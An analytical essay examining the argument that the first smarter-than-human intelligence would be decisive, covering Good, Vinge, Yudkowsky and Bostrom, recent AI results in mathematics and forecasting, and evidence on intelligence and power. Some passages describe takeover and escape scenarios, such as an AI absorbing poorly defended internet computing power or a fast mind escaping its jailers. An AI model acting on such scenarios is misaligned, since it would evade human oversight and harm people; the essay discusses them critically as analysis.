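# The argument that the first smarter-than-human intelligence would be decisive

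## The claim and the steps of the argument

Since about 1960, a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and AI researchers have argued that the first technology to raise intelligence beyond the human range would matter more than any other invention. By intelligence beyond the human range, they mean roughly a mind more able than the most able humans at nearly every kind of thinking. The technology might be artificial intelligence, a brain-computer interface (a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or does both), or a drug or genetic change that improves the brain itself. Their usual reason is that people or machines would use improved intelligence to improve intelligence again. They expect this feedback cycle to produce a rapid, accelerating rise in intelligence, which is still called an "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's term.

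Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the nonprofit Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gave a compact version of the argument in a 2007 talk, the *5-Minute Singularity Intro*. He began by saying that the chairs in the room, and most of what his listeners could see, were by-products of human intelligence. By intelligence he meant the mental abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees, rather than book learning, and he included social skill because it also sits in the brain. If intelligence is the source of technology, he argued, then a technology that improves intelligence "closes the loop". If someone builds a brain-computer interface that makes its users substantially smarter, those users will probably design the next interface, and the users of that one will do a still better job on the third. Bionic arms for soldiers would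 not have the same effect, because humanity did not get where it is by lifting more than other species, and strong arms do not help people design stronger ones.

Yudkowsky compared the process to a pen balanced on its end, which falls the rest of the way after the slightest tilt. The comparison goes further than his reasoning supports. Smarter designers should build a better second interface, but it does not follow that each step will come sooner than the last or be as large. Much of the later dispute is about whether the steps would do so.

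### From Good to the Singularity Institute

The idea was then almost fifty years old. In the lecture *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" as soon as a machine was good enough to design a better one. People would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and whether this led to utopia or human extermination would depend on how the machines handled those problems.

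Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how engineers might build such an intelligence. They would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably match a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would then educate this machine and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good called the progress that could follow "explosive", meaning far faster than any science had ever seen, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

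Good considered that machines might have a ceiling. In that case, he hoped that specially bred men and women might find a way past it. A footnote raises the worry that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might become impossible to organise, as firms and countries can. Good preferred other explanations, though, for why people are not cleverer than they are. An editor of the volume added that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress. That caution still holds, although the editor's example, psychical research, has aged badly.

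In a widely quoted passage, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out this condition, including the one that opens Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Gizmodo has pointed out that they also nearly always omit the paper's first sentence, where Good claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early.

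Good was more confident that the machine's effect would be large than that it would be beneficial. He took another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but remarked that the sign was uncertain.

Most of Good's deduction holds up. If humans managed to build the machine at the limit of their ability, and the machine is far better than humans at building machines, it should be able to build something better than itself, unless it is already at some natural limit. The deduction doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build. For example, if each machine adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain never passes twice the first gain. Good also thought it more probable than not that all this would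 happen within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't weaken his argument, which is about what happens once the machine exists.

Good focused mainly on machines. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued that superhuman intellect might come from computers, from large computer networks together with their users, from interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhuman, or from biological improvements to the brain. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. This reasoning is partly fair, but Vinge himself said that the first three routes all depend on better computer hardware, so they could all stall together. He thought intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence instead of building a separate machine mind, would be easier.

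Vinge argued by analogy that progress would be fast. Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, because their adaptations have to be tested in the real world. Humans can run such tests in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these simulations faster still would leave us as far behind as we left the animals, and he saw no reason why their work would not include making even more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. He called the event the Singularity and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Unusually for someone who expected it, he also described how it might fail to happen. Engineers would never manage to automate the design work needed for further hardware progress, performance would level off, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

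The Singularity Institute combined these ideas in *What is the Singularity?* (2010). The date is that of a blog's repost, and the Institute's argument is older. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, already quoted a version that named brain enhancement, direct links between brains and computers, and AI. The 2010 text adds genetic engineering and the scanning and emulation of brains. Several independent technologies could produce smarter-than-human minds, the Institute wrote, and "all it takes is one" that succeeds. The loop would be clearest in an AI that improves its own source code, but it would also arise among enhanced humans, though more slowly at first.

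By 2009 the argument had reached a general magazine, *GOOD*, where Anissimov and Roko Mijic wrote a miniseries. They asked why smarter minds deserve more attention than spaceflight or clean energy, a question earlier writers had mostly skipped. In the second instalment, Mijic answered that we take our own intelligence for granted, and pointed out that no chimpanzee has won a Nobel Prize. Humans took over a four-billion-year-old biosphere in a few tens of thousands of years and wiped out a great many other species, and a mind that exceeded ours as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's could be expected to do something comparable. Mijic was more careful than Good had been about self-improvement, writing that such minds would "stand a good chance" of working out how to make themselves smarter.

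Accounts differ on when the last great jump in intelligence happened. Yudkowsky put it tens of thousands of years ago and the Institute a hundred thousand, while Mijic at one point dated the rapid rise of humans to 12,000 years ago. Mijic's date is awkward for the argument because it is roughly when farming began, long after people had modern brains. If the takeover of the planet dates from farming, something besides a better brain set it off. The obvious candidates are accumulated knowledge and denser populations, and a smarter mind would not automatically bring its own.

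### Six premises

Laid end to end, what these authors claim comes to six premises.

1. Intelligence is the main source of power, by way of the technology and organisation it makes possible.
2. Some technology can raise intelligence beyond the human range.
3. The resulting minds speed up the next improvement in intelligence.
4. The cycle is strong enough to accelerate. It does not just run on at a steady pace, or fade out.
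5. Whoever is ahead pulls away from rivals.
6. The lead becomes lasting control.

The argument depends on premise 1 more than its defenders usually acknowledge. When the mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky in 2011 for his column *This Week's Finds*, Yudkowsky complained of people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, as if guns grew on trees. He is right that intelligence produced the gun, but it took many people several centuries, and the person holding one today could seldom have invented it. It is easy to accept that intelligence is the source of a civilisation's power, but the argument often needs the further claim that a single very intelligent mind would be powerful.

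Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the phrase "positive feedback" covers both. Premise 3 requires only that one improvement speeds up the next, as when a research group hires a brilliant colleague and makes its next advance sooner. Premise 4 is about whether this effect, over many rounds, is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Good's 1965 paragraph moves from premise 3 to premise 4 with no support except the word "unquestionably".

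Yudkowsky supported premise 6 with an analogy. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Yudkowsky argued that a mind able to modify itself precisely would likewise tend to keep its original goals, so the goals of the first mind smart enough to self-improve might determine the whole future of Earth-originating intelligence. He told Baez that he could not yet turn this into a formal argument, because the standard mathematics of rational choice breaks down when an agent modifies the part of itself that does the modifying. Even if the Gandhi argument is sound, it supports only half of premise 6, because a mind that keeps its goals can still lose power.

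The word "Singularity" has stood for several of these premises at once. To separate them, Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, distinguished three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. Accelerating Change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because it feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that the change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Event Horizon, Vinge's school, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future, since you would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do. Yudkowsky put Good and himself in the third school, Intelligence Explosion, which holds that using technology to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence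 is what produces technology. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes both that the future is predictable and that smarter minds will not change the trend's pace.

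The Event Horizon school's core claim is close to premises 1 and 2. The Intelligence Explosion school's core claim is premise 3, and its strong claim is premise 4. The argument doesn't need Kurzweil's smooth curves. Premises 5 and 6, which make the first arrival decisive, come from none of the schools. They are also hard to reconcile with the strong Event Horizon claim, because if the world after smarter minds is wholly unpredictable, nobody can predict who will run it.

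### Three conclusions, and two meanings of "first"

The claim that the first smarter-than-human intelligence would decide everything combines three conclusions that people tend to treat as one. They are that the change would be very large, that the first to arrive would win, and that the win would last. Each rests on different premises, so it is better to consider them separately.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to predict a very large change. *What is the Singularity?* places the key moment at the rise of smarter-than-human intelligence, not at self-improvement or sheer speed. "One mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level would represent a Singularity", the Institute wrote, and the likelihood of further improvements does not reduce the impact of the first. It argued that people in the fifteenth century could not have predicted the twentieth, even though brains had not changed in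 between, so a real change in brains should make the future far harder to predict. A critic who shows that the feedback cycle would fizzle out has therefore not refuted the Institute's main conclusion.

The drawback is that the argument now depends entirely on premise 1, in its demanding form. The only precedent is the rise of humans, which took a whole species thousands of years. One human born among chimpanzees would not have built a spaceship. The precedent fits better if the new mind can be copied, since one would soon become many. But copying is an extra assumption, and it is much more plausible for software than for a person with an implant.

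Premise 5 is that the first smarter-than-human intelligence would win out over its rivals. *This Week's Finds (Week 313)* (Baez 2011), the last part of Baez's interview with Yudkowsky, records Yudkowsky's guess that the first AI past some critical threshold of self-improvement "takes all the marbles". One threshold he had in mind was like the point at which a chain reaction in a uranium pile begins to sustain itself, which is premise 4 again. Another was the point at which an AI first becomes smart enough to absorb all the poorly defended computing power on the internet. Premise 5 could therefore hold even if premise 4 fails, because such a one-off seizure of resources could put the leader out of reach without any accelerating cycle.

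Premise 5 can also fail where premise 4 holds, as in a scenario Good described in 1962. He expected explosive progress and imagined that the first two machines might be American and Russian. He thought they would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine, rather than one crushing the other. Good offered this as a possible route to world government. The scenario is strange, and he told it partly as a joke, but it is internally consistent. Vinge's view of competition raises another problem for premise 5. He thought the advantages of automation were so compelling that a government that forbade it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. If so, there are always rivals close behind, and only a very fast cycle or a very large single step would open a wide gap.

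A lasting win also requires premise 6. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", but a power with that lead might choose not to dominate the world, or might do so and then fall apart. Lasting control also does not strictly require a victor, since Good's merged machine would have had it without beating anyone.

The phrase "whichever is first" also causes confusion, because it can refer to a kind of technology or to whoever holds it. The Institute meant kinds of technology when it wrote that one is enough, be it AI, brain-computer interfaces or something unforeseen, since the transition can begin from any of them. When Yudkowsky spoke of marbles, he meant a particular AI. AI could be the first kind of technology to pass the human range, but if a dozen companies got there within a few months of one another, no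 holder would have won. The first technology could also start the process and a later one finish it. Implants, for example, could come first, help their users a little, and matter mainly because those users went on to build the AI. Good's bred geniuses, who might break the ceiling on machines, had that sort of role, and so do the biologically augmented humans whom the Institute imagined working on an AI project.

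Yudkowsky's circle has since stopped treating the technologies as interchangeable. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the attempt to keep up "doomed". It argues that an AI could do whatever a person with a brain-computer interface could do, but thousands of times faster and with far more computers under its control. The page still recommends augmenting humans, because smarter people might help.

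## What "smarter than human" means

Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Bostrom relaxed this slightly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Neither definition specifies how such a mind would differ from ours. It might think faster, think better, or consist of many minds working together, and an argument that holds for one of these may fail for another.

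### Faster minds and better minds

In 1993 Vinge called a mind like ours that runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He plainly thought it would not.

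The Singularity Institute's *What is the Singularity?* concludes that it should be physically possible to think at least a million times faster than a human. It bases this on a comparison of neurons with electronics. Signals travel along the fastest neurons at 150 metres per second, and light is two million times faster. Most neurons fire at most 200 times a second, while a chip of the time ran through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. At a million times human speed, a subjective year would pass in about 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates to the present in under twenty-two hours.

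The arithmetic is right, but faster parts do not guarantee equally fast thought. A brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses working in parallel, and a computer with far fewer parts has to do their work in sequence, so it loses much of its speed advantage. The million-fold speedup is a guess about what physics permits. A mind that fast would also have to wait for the outside world, and a one-day experiment would take more than 2,700 subjective years.

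Vinge thought that weak superhumanity could still be dangerous, and he used it to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely find a way out within some years of your own time. Ten of those years would be about five minutes for the jailers.

The dog example shows that speed can't supply an ability that a mind lacks altogether. But humans may not lack any such ability. A thousand years of human life produced a great deal of insight with much the same brains, so a sped-up human might make progress that a sped-up dog would not. However, the progress since Socrates took billions of people, with the whole world to experiment on. Vinge and the Institute each suggested abilities that humans lack. Vinge thought that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech, and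 copy and merge parts of themselves. The Institute counted full access to one's own source code as a kind of smartness in itself.

The Institute agreed with Vinge that better minds matter more than faster ones. It pointed out that humans have brains three times as large as a chimpanzee's and prefrontal areas six times as large, without a thousandfold gain in speed. This is good evidence that fairly modest changes to a brain can have huge effects. But the comparison with chimpanzees can't show whether another such change is possible above the human level.

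Bostrom keeps both of Vinge's kinds and adds a third. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom thought each kind could eventually build the other two, so it might not matter much which came first. That is plausible if fast or numerous human-like minds can work out how to build a better one, but not if, like the dog, they never could.

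### Chess engines, companies and assisted scientists

A chess engine plays chess better than any person, but it is not the kind of machine Good had in mind. It cannot design a chess engine, so it cannot start the intelligence explosion he described.

A large company or the scientific community is harder to rule out as a smarter-than-human intelligence, since groups can do things no individual could do alone, such as design an airliner. If the standard is the most able single person, organised science met it centuries ago. Science also has a feedback cycle of sorts, since scientists build better instruments and train better scientists. Bostrom excluded existing organisations by requiring a collective superintelligence to outdo today's collectives as well as today's individuals. That seems reasonable, but a single machine mind should then have to meet the same standard, because it could be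 cleverer than any living physicist and still know and do much less than physicists do together.

Adding members does not always make a collective smarter, either. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and teams of AI bots. A team of the ten best bots nearly tied the professionals, scoring 0.26 points per question below them, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them.

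It is also unclear whether a scientist with an AI assistant counts as smarter than human. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that measure, superhuman intelligence had already arrived, without much consequence. Excluding such pairs would also exclude Vinge's preferred route to the Singularity, intelligence amplification, in which the human and the computer together become the superhuman mind. He did not say at what point a pair would start to count.

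### The AI systems of late 2026

A far more impressive pair appeared on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

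Claude's share of this work is hard to determine. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the months of expert guidance behind the proof with a batch of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do on its own than the Riemann proof, which shows what an expert and an AI can do together.

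Proofs of long-open problems are strong evidence of smarter-than-human ability in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, one of its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof dates from 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed a day later. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn around, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

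The earlier batch gives a better idea of how reliable the ability is. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372, with complete solutions for 63 percent of those and special cases for another 27 percent. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The model had no reported results on more than nine in ten problems, so it is uneven even within mathematics. But human experts had solved none of these problems, and no living mathematician could make progress on hundreds of them across most branches of the subject. On any sensible reading, AI is now beyond the human range in solving mathematical problems, though people can still be better at a particular one.

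This happened quickly. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI model had scored six out of ten on First Proof, a set of unpublished problems, short of what top mathematicians could do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Any list of things that AI still does worse than people is likely to become outdated.

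In Bostrom's terms, the speed is easier to judge than the quality. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas. If Alpöge's proof contains an idea that no human would ever have had, it is a sign of strong superhumanity. Nobody can tell yet, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, drafted with three AI systems within two days of the release, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Alessandro Masullo also wrote a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. If mathematicians can make it work, the theorem was within human reach, but Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

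AI seems to be worse at explaining mathematics than at finding it. OpenAI described its late-October manuscripts as a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October batch, had already promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

AI and skilled people are roughly level at forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring cup. In Wilson's comparison of bots with professional forecasters, the professionals were slightly ahead. The best bots trailed them by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the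 summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 percent of the time. In the individual rankings, however, the top four forecasters were all human, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Others disagree about whether this amounts to a draw. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best models about level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that language models had not yet matched them in its work for clients, though it conceded that its sample was small. Its more interesting complaint was that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when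 the right response to dramatic news is to leave the forecast alone. The best human forecasters probably still have a small edge, down from a large one a year ago.

There is much less evidence on tasks without clear scores. Williams suggests that we may live in a world where AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. This is hard to test because the quality of a wedding plan can't be formally verified the way a proof can in Lean.

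### Whether there is one threshold

Machine ability has risen unevenly, so the dates on which machines first outdo the best human at different intellectual tasks are decades apart. There is therefore no single moment when machines become smarter than us. For chess the date was about 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. For famous open problems in mathematics it was 2026. For forecasting it may be about now, and for other tasks it has not come. Good's machine must outdo the best human at every task, so it arrives only on the last of these dates.

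Good's definition is therefore a poor guide to when the major effects would begin. A system that surpassed people at everything except one minor task would not qualify, although the world would surely have changed a good deal by then. If surpassing people at any single task were enough, a pocket calculator would qualify. One could average across tasks instead, but the average depends on how much weight each task gets, and there is no natural choice of weights. Which company's system counts as first could then depend on whether the weights favour mathematics or persuasion.

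This complicates an argument about "the first" smarter-than-human mind. If there are many firsts, spread over years and among several companies, there may be no single decisive arrival. People would also see some of the change coming. As long as a machine has weaknesses that matter, it needs people to make up for them, as Alpöge did when he steered Claude, and those people keep some influence over what it does.

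In a post that Williams quotes, Yudkowsky called the Riemann problem the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, and compared news of the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15 percent enrichment. The comparison assumes that intelligence, like enrichment, can be measured by a single number, which is in dispute. Anyone who can reach 15 percent enrichment is well on the way to a bomb, but if intelligence is several abilities that can vary independently, great strength in one is weaker evidence of strength in the others. Bostrom's book describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The actual proof needed much less than that, which suggests that the problem was a narrower test than it had seemed.

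Defenders of the argument can reply that they mean general ability, of the kind that separates humans from chimpanzees, rather than skill at chess or number theory. A mind can be general without being best at everything, so long as it can learn almost anything. Under this definition, a chess engine is no longer a counterexample, but the threshold becomes vague again, and success in mathematics is no longer clear evidence that we are close to it.

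The other, more precise version sets the threshold at the point when a machine becomes better than people at improving intelligence, because that ability drives the feedback cycle. For an AI, this mostly means AI research. A machine could be bad at many other things and still start the cycle. Good's deduction still holds, because it relies on only one of the activities he listed, the design of machines. Williams notes that the kind of mathematics in the Riemann proof looks similar to the optimisation that makes AI models more capable, though he adds that nobody knows whether it will speed up their improvement.

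I think this is the better reply, but skill at AI research is itself a combination of abilities. The research takes ideas, programming and a sense of which experiments are worth running, as well as computers to run them on, and a machine could be far ahead in one of these and held back by another. A machine that excelled only at AI research would also have to use that skill to fix its other weaknesses before it was powerful in the way the argument requires. In mathematics, it could quickly check its answers with a proof checker, but a prediction about next year takes a year to score, and people may never agree on how to score judgement in politics or business. Unless it found a way round this, the first machine to pass the threshold for the feedback cycle could still depend on people for much else.

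## Intelligence as a source of power

A machine could outdo people at every mental task and still change little if mental ability did not bring power. Most writers who think it does begin with the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

### From chimpanzees to people

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar bodies, yet humans dominate the planet and chimpanzees survive where humans let them. A fairly modest change in the brain seems to have produced this enormous difference in power, and according to the argument, the next such change will do the same.

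In his 2007 talk, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory and, a few days later, has molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). In his article with Anissimov, Mijic thought a series of self-improving minds could probably cure every human disease, harvest the sun's entire energy output and colonise the galaxy at close to the speed of light.

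In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom wrote that humanity owes its position to the ingenuity of its brains. He added that every invention and theory has had to pass through the "birth canal of the human intellect", so brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

The human example covers only one step, from something like a chimpanzee to a human. Using it to predict what a smarter mind would do means assuming that another step of similar size would bring a similar gain in power. Power might keep rising with intelligence, or it might have risen sharply once, when our ancestors acquired language or something like it, and then levelled off. No scale measures chimpanzees, people and machines in the same units, so nobody can say what a step of similar size would be. A smarter mind would also arrive among billions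 of people who have a great deal of technology, whereas early humans spread through a world in which no other species had any.

Mijic counted as intelligence every useful skill that people perform with their brains, from language and planning to social sense. This definition makes it nearly a tautology that intelligence made humans powerful. But it also makes it much harder to show that a particular machine is more intelligent than humans, since the machine could be better at mathematics and worse at persuasion.

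### Culture as the rival explanation

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, gives a different account of human success in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. People copy one another, keep what works and teach it to their children, so over many generations a group acquires techniques that none of its members could have invented alone. On this view, human power comes mostly from these accumulated techniques, and individual brains are less impressive than we like to think. Henrich's best evidence is what happens to intelligent people who lose access to such knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local people knew how to prepare safely but the explorers did not.

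Culture also accounts for the long delay between the arrival of modern brains and the rise of farming. An example from Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), illustrates the role of culture. He wrote that someone from 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a house, because they would not know how a gas's pressure affects its temperature. He offered this as a smaller version of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. But people in 1517 had the same brains as we do, so the gap between them and us consists entirely of knowledge that people have built up since then.

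*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tests two explanations of human ability. If humans just have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes at every kind of task by a similar margin. If humans instead have special skills for learning from others, children too young for school should beat apes on social tasks but roughly match them on physical ones. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or raking it in with a stick. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what another person saw or intended.

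These are the average percentages of correct responses:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding a failed intention | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and chimpanzees were far better with the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape. The gap was by far the largest in learning from a demonstration, the skill culture most obviously needs. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans are just smarter all round. But they noted that children also did better on the causal tasks that required a judgement before handling any objects, so the distinctive human ability might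 be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had many years of growth ahead, so we can infer little about adults from their equal scores. The tests may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to get results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported much the same for ravens. A test on which monkeys, ravens and apes all do about equally well could easily miss a difference in general intelligence between apes and toddlers. The social gap is more convincing because the same battery did detect it.

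Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison can reasonably reply that culture needs brains able to carry it. The apes in the study had grown up in close contact with human culture, yet they solved only about one in ten of the problems after watching someone solve them. Bostrom's essay had already credited brains with both social organisation and the accumulation of knowledge. The two explanations are therefore compatible. A change in the brain made it possible to accumulate culture, which over many thousands of years brought power.

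However, this combined account suggests that humans crossed a threshold when they diverged from chimpanzees, and a species crosses a given threshold only once. A mind somewhat better than ours at learning from others would accumulate knowledge faster, but it would not be starting that process, as the first humans did. Anyone who expects a second jump of the same kind should be able to say what new ability would cause it.

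AI could share knowledge far better than people, who pass it on slowly, by speech and writing, and whose children each start from nothing. Bostrom pointed out that each copy of an artificial mind could start with everything its predecessors knew. Developers already train AI systems on a large share of what people have written, so these systems inherit much of human culture. Whatever one copy learns can in principle go to all the others. Henrich's account therefore gives a reason to take AI seriously, even though it looks like an objection to the argument. If sharing knowledge made humans powerful, something that shares it far better could be more powerful still. This reasoning applies much less to a person with a brain implant, who can't be copied.

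Yudkowsky went further and suggested that a machine might not need to inherit human culture. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of the board game Go and surpassed all human knowledge of the game after playing against itself for three days. No human could have reinvented the game's strategy alone. Yudkowsky argued that human civilisation also taught itself, without outside help. But a computer can simulate a game of Go exactly, millions of times. People learned about medicine and farming by trying things on bodies and fields, and such trials are slow for any mind. The example shows that a machine can quickly replace accumulated culture in a subject it can simulate perfectly, but most subjects can't be simulated that way.

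### Ability and success among people

If intelligence brings power, more intelligent people should have more power. Income is a crude measure of power, but governments record it for whole populations. The Nordic countries also tested the intelligence of nearly all young men for conscription.

The best-known of these studies seems to count against the argument. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. The two rose together over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 percent (Linköping University, 2023).

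Luck could produce this pattern even if ability always helps. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Highly skilled people do very well in the model, but they are rare, and luck can't lift them much because they would have succeeded anyway. Moderately skilled people are common, so the lucky ones among them take many of the top places. A plateau produced this way means that a very high income is poor evidence of very high ability, but it doesn't show that very high ability fails to raise income, which is the question that matters here.

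The Swedish plateau does not appear in Finland or Norway. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö used records of more than 350,000 men in each country, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top percentile of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners, and the link was steepest at the upper end, whichever way they looked at it. Terviö's early note on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), reported that 29 percent of the top percentile had the highest of nine possible test grades. Terviö could not explain the contrast with Sweden but suggested, among other possibilities, that the two countries might separate earnings from capital income differently.

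Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, also studied Swedish conscripts and found that ability predicts income from capital almost three times as strongly as it predicts earnings from work. The gap stayed large after they adjusted for education, savings and parental background. A study of wages may therefore miss some of what the cleverest men gain, especially those who own companies. The Swedish wage plateau is probably real, but it is weak evidence that intelligence stops being useful at some level.

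Studies from other countries have found similar results. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* used data on 48,558 people from four long-running American and British surveys, and found no score beyond which more ability stopped helping. The effects were often modest, though. Ability accounted for between almost none and about a quarter of the differences between people, depending on the outcome.

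Researchers have also followed exceptionally able children into adulthood. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected 1,528 Californian children with an average IQ of 151. None of them became an unambiguous genius, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Do super high IQ children end up successful?* (2018), and Nautilus reports that two boys whom Terman's test missed later won Nobel Prizes. The likely reason is that Nobel laureates are rare, as the title of a paper by Warne and colleagues (2019) indicates, *Low Base Rates Prevented Terman from Identifying Future Nobelists*. If one person in a million won a Nobel Prize in science and a very high IQ made winning a hundred times more likely, a group of Terman's size would produce 0.15 winners on average.

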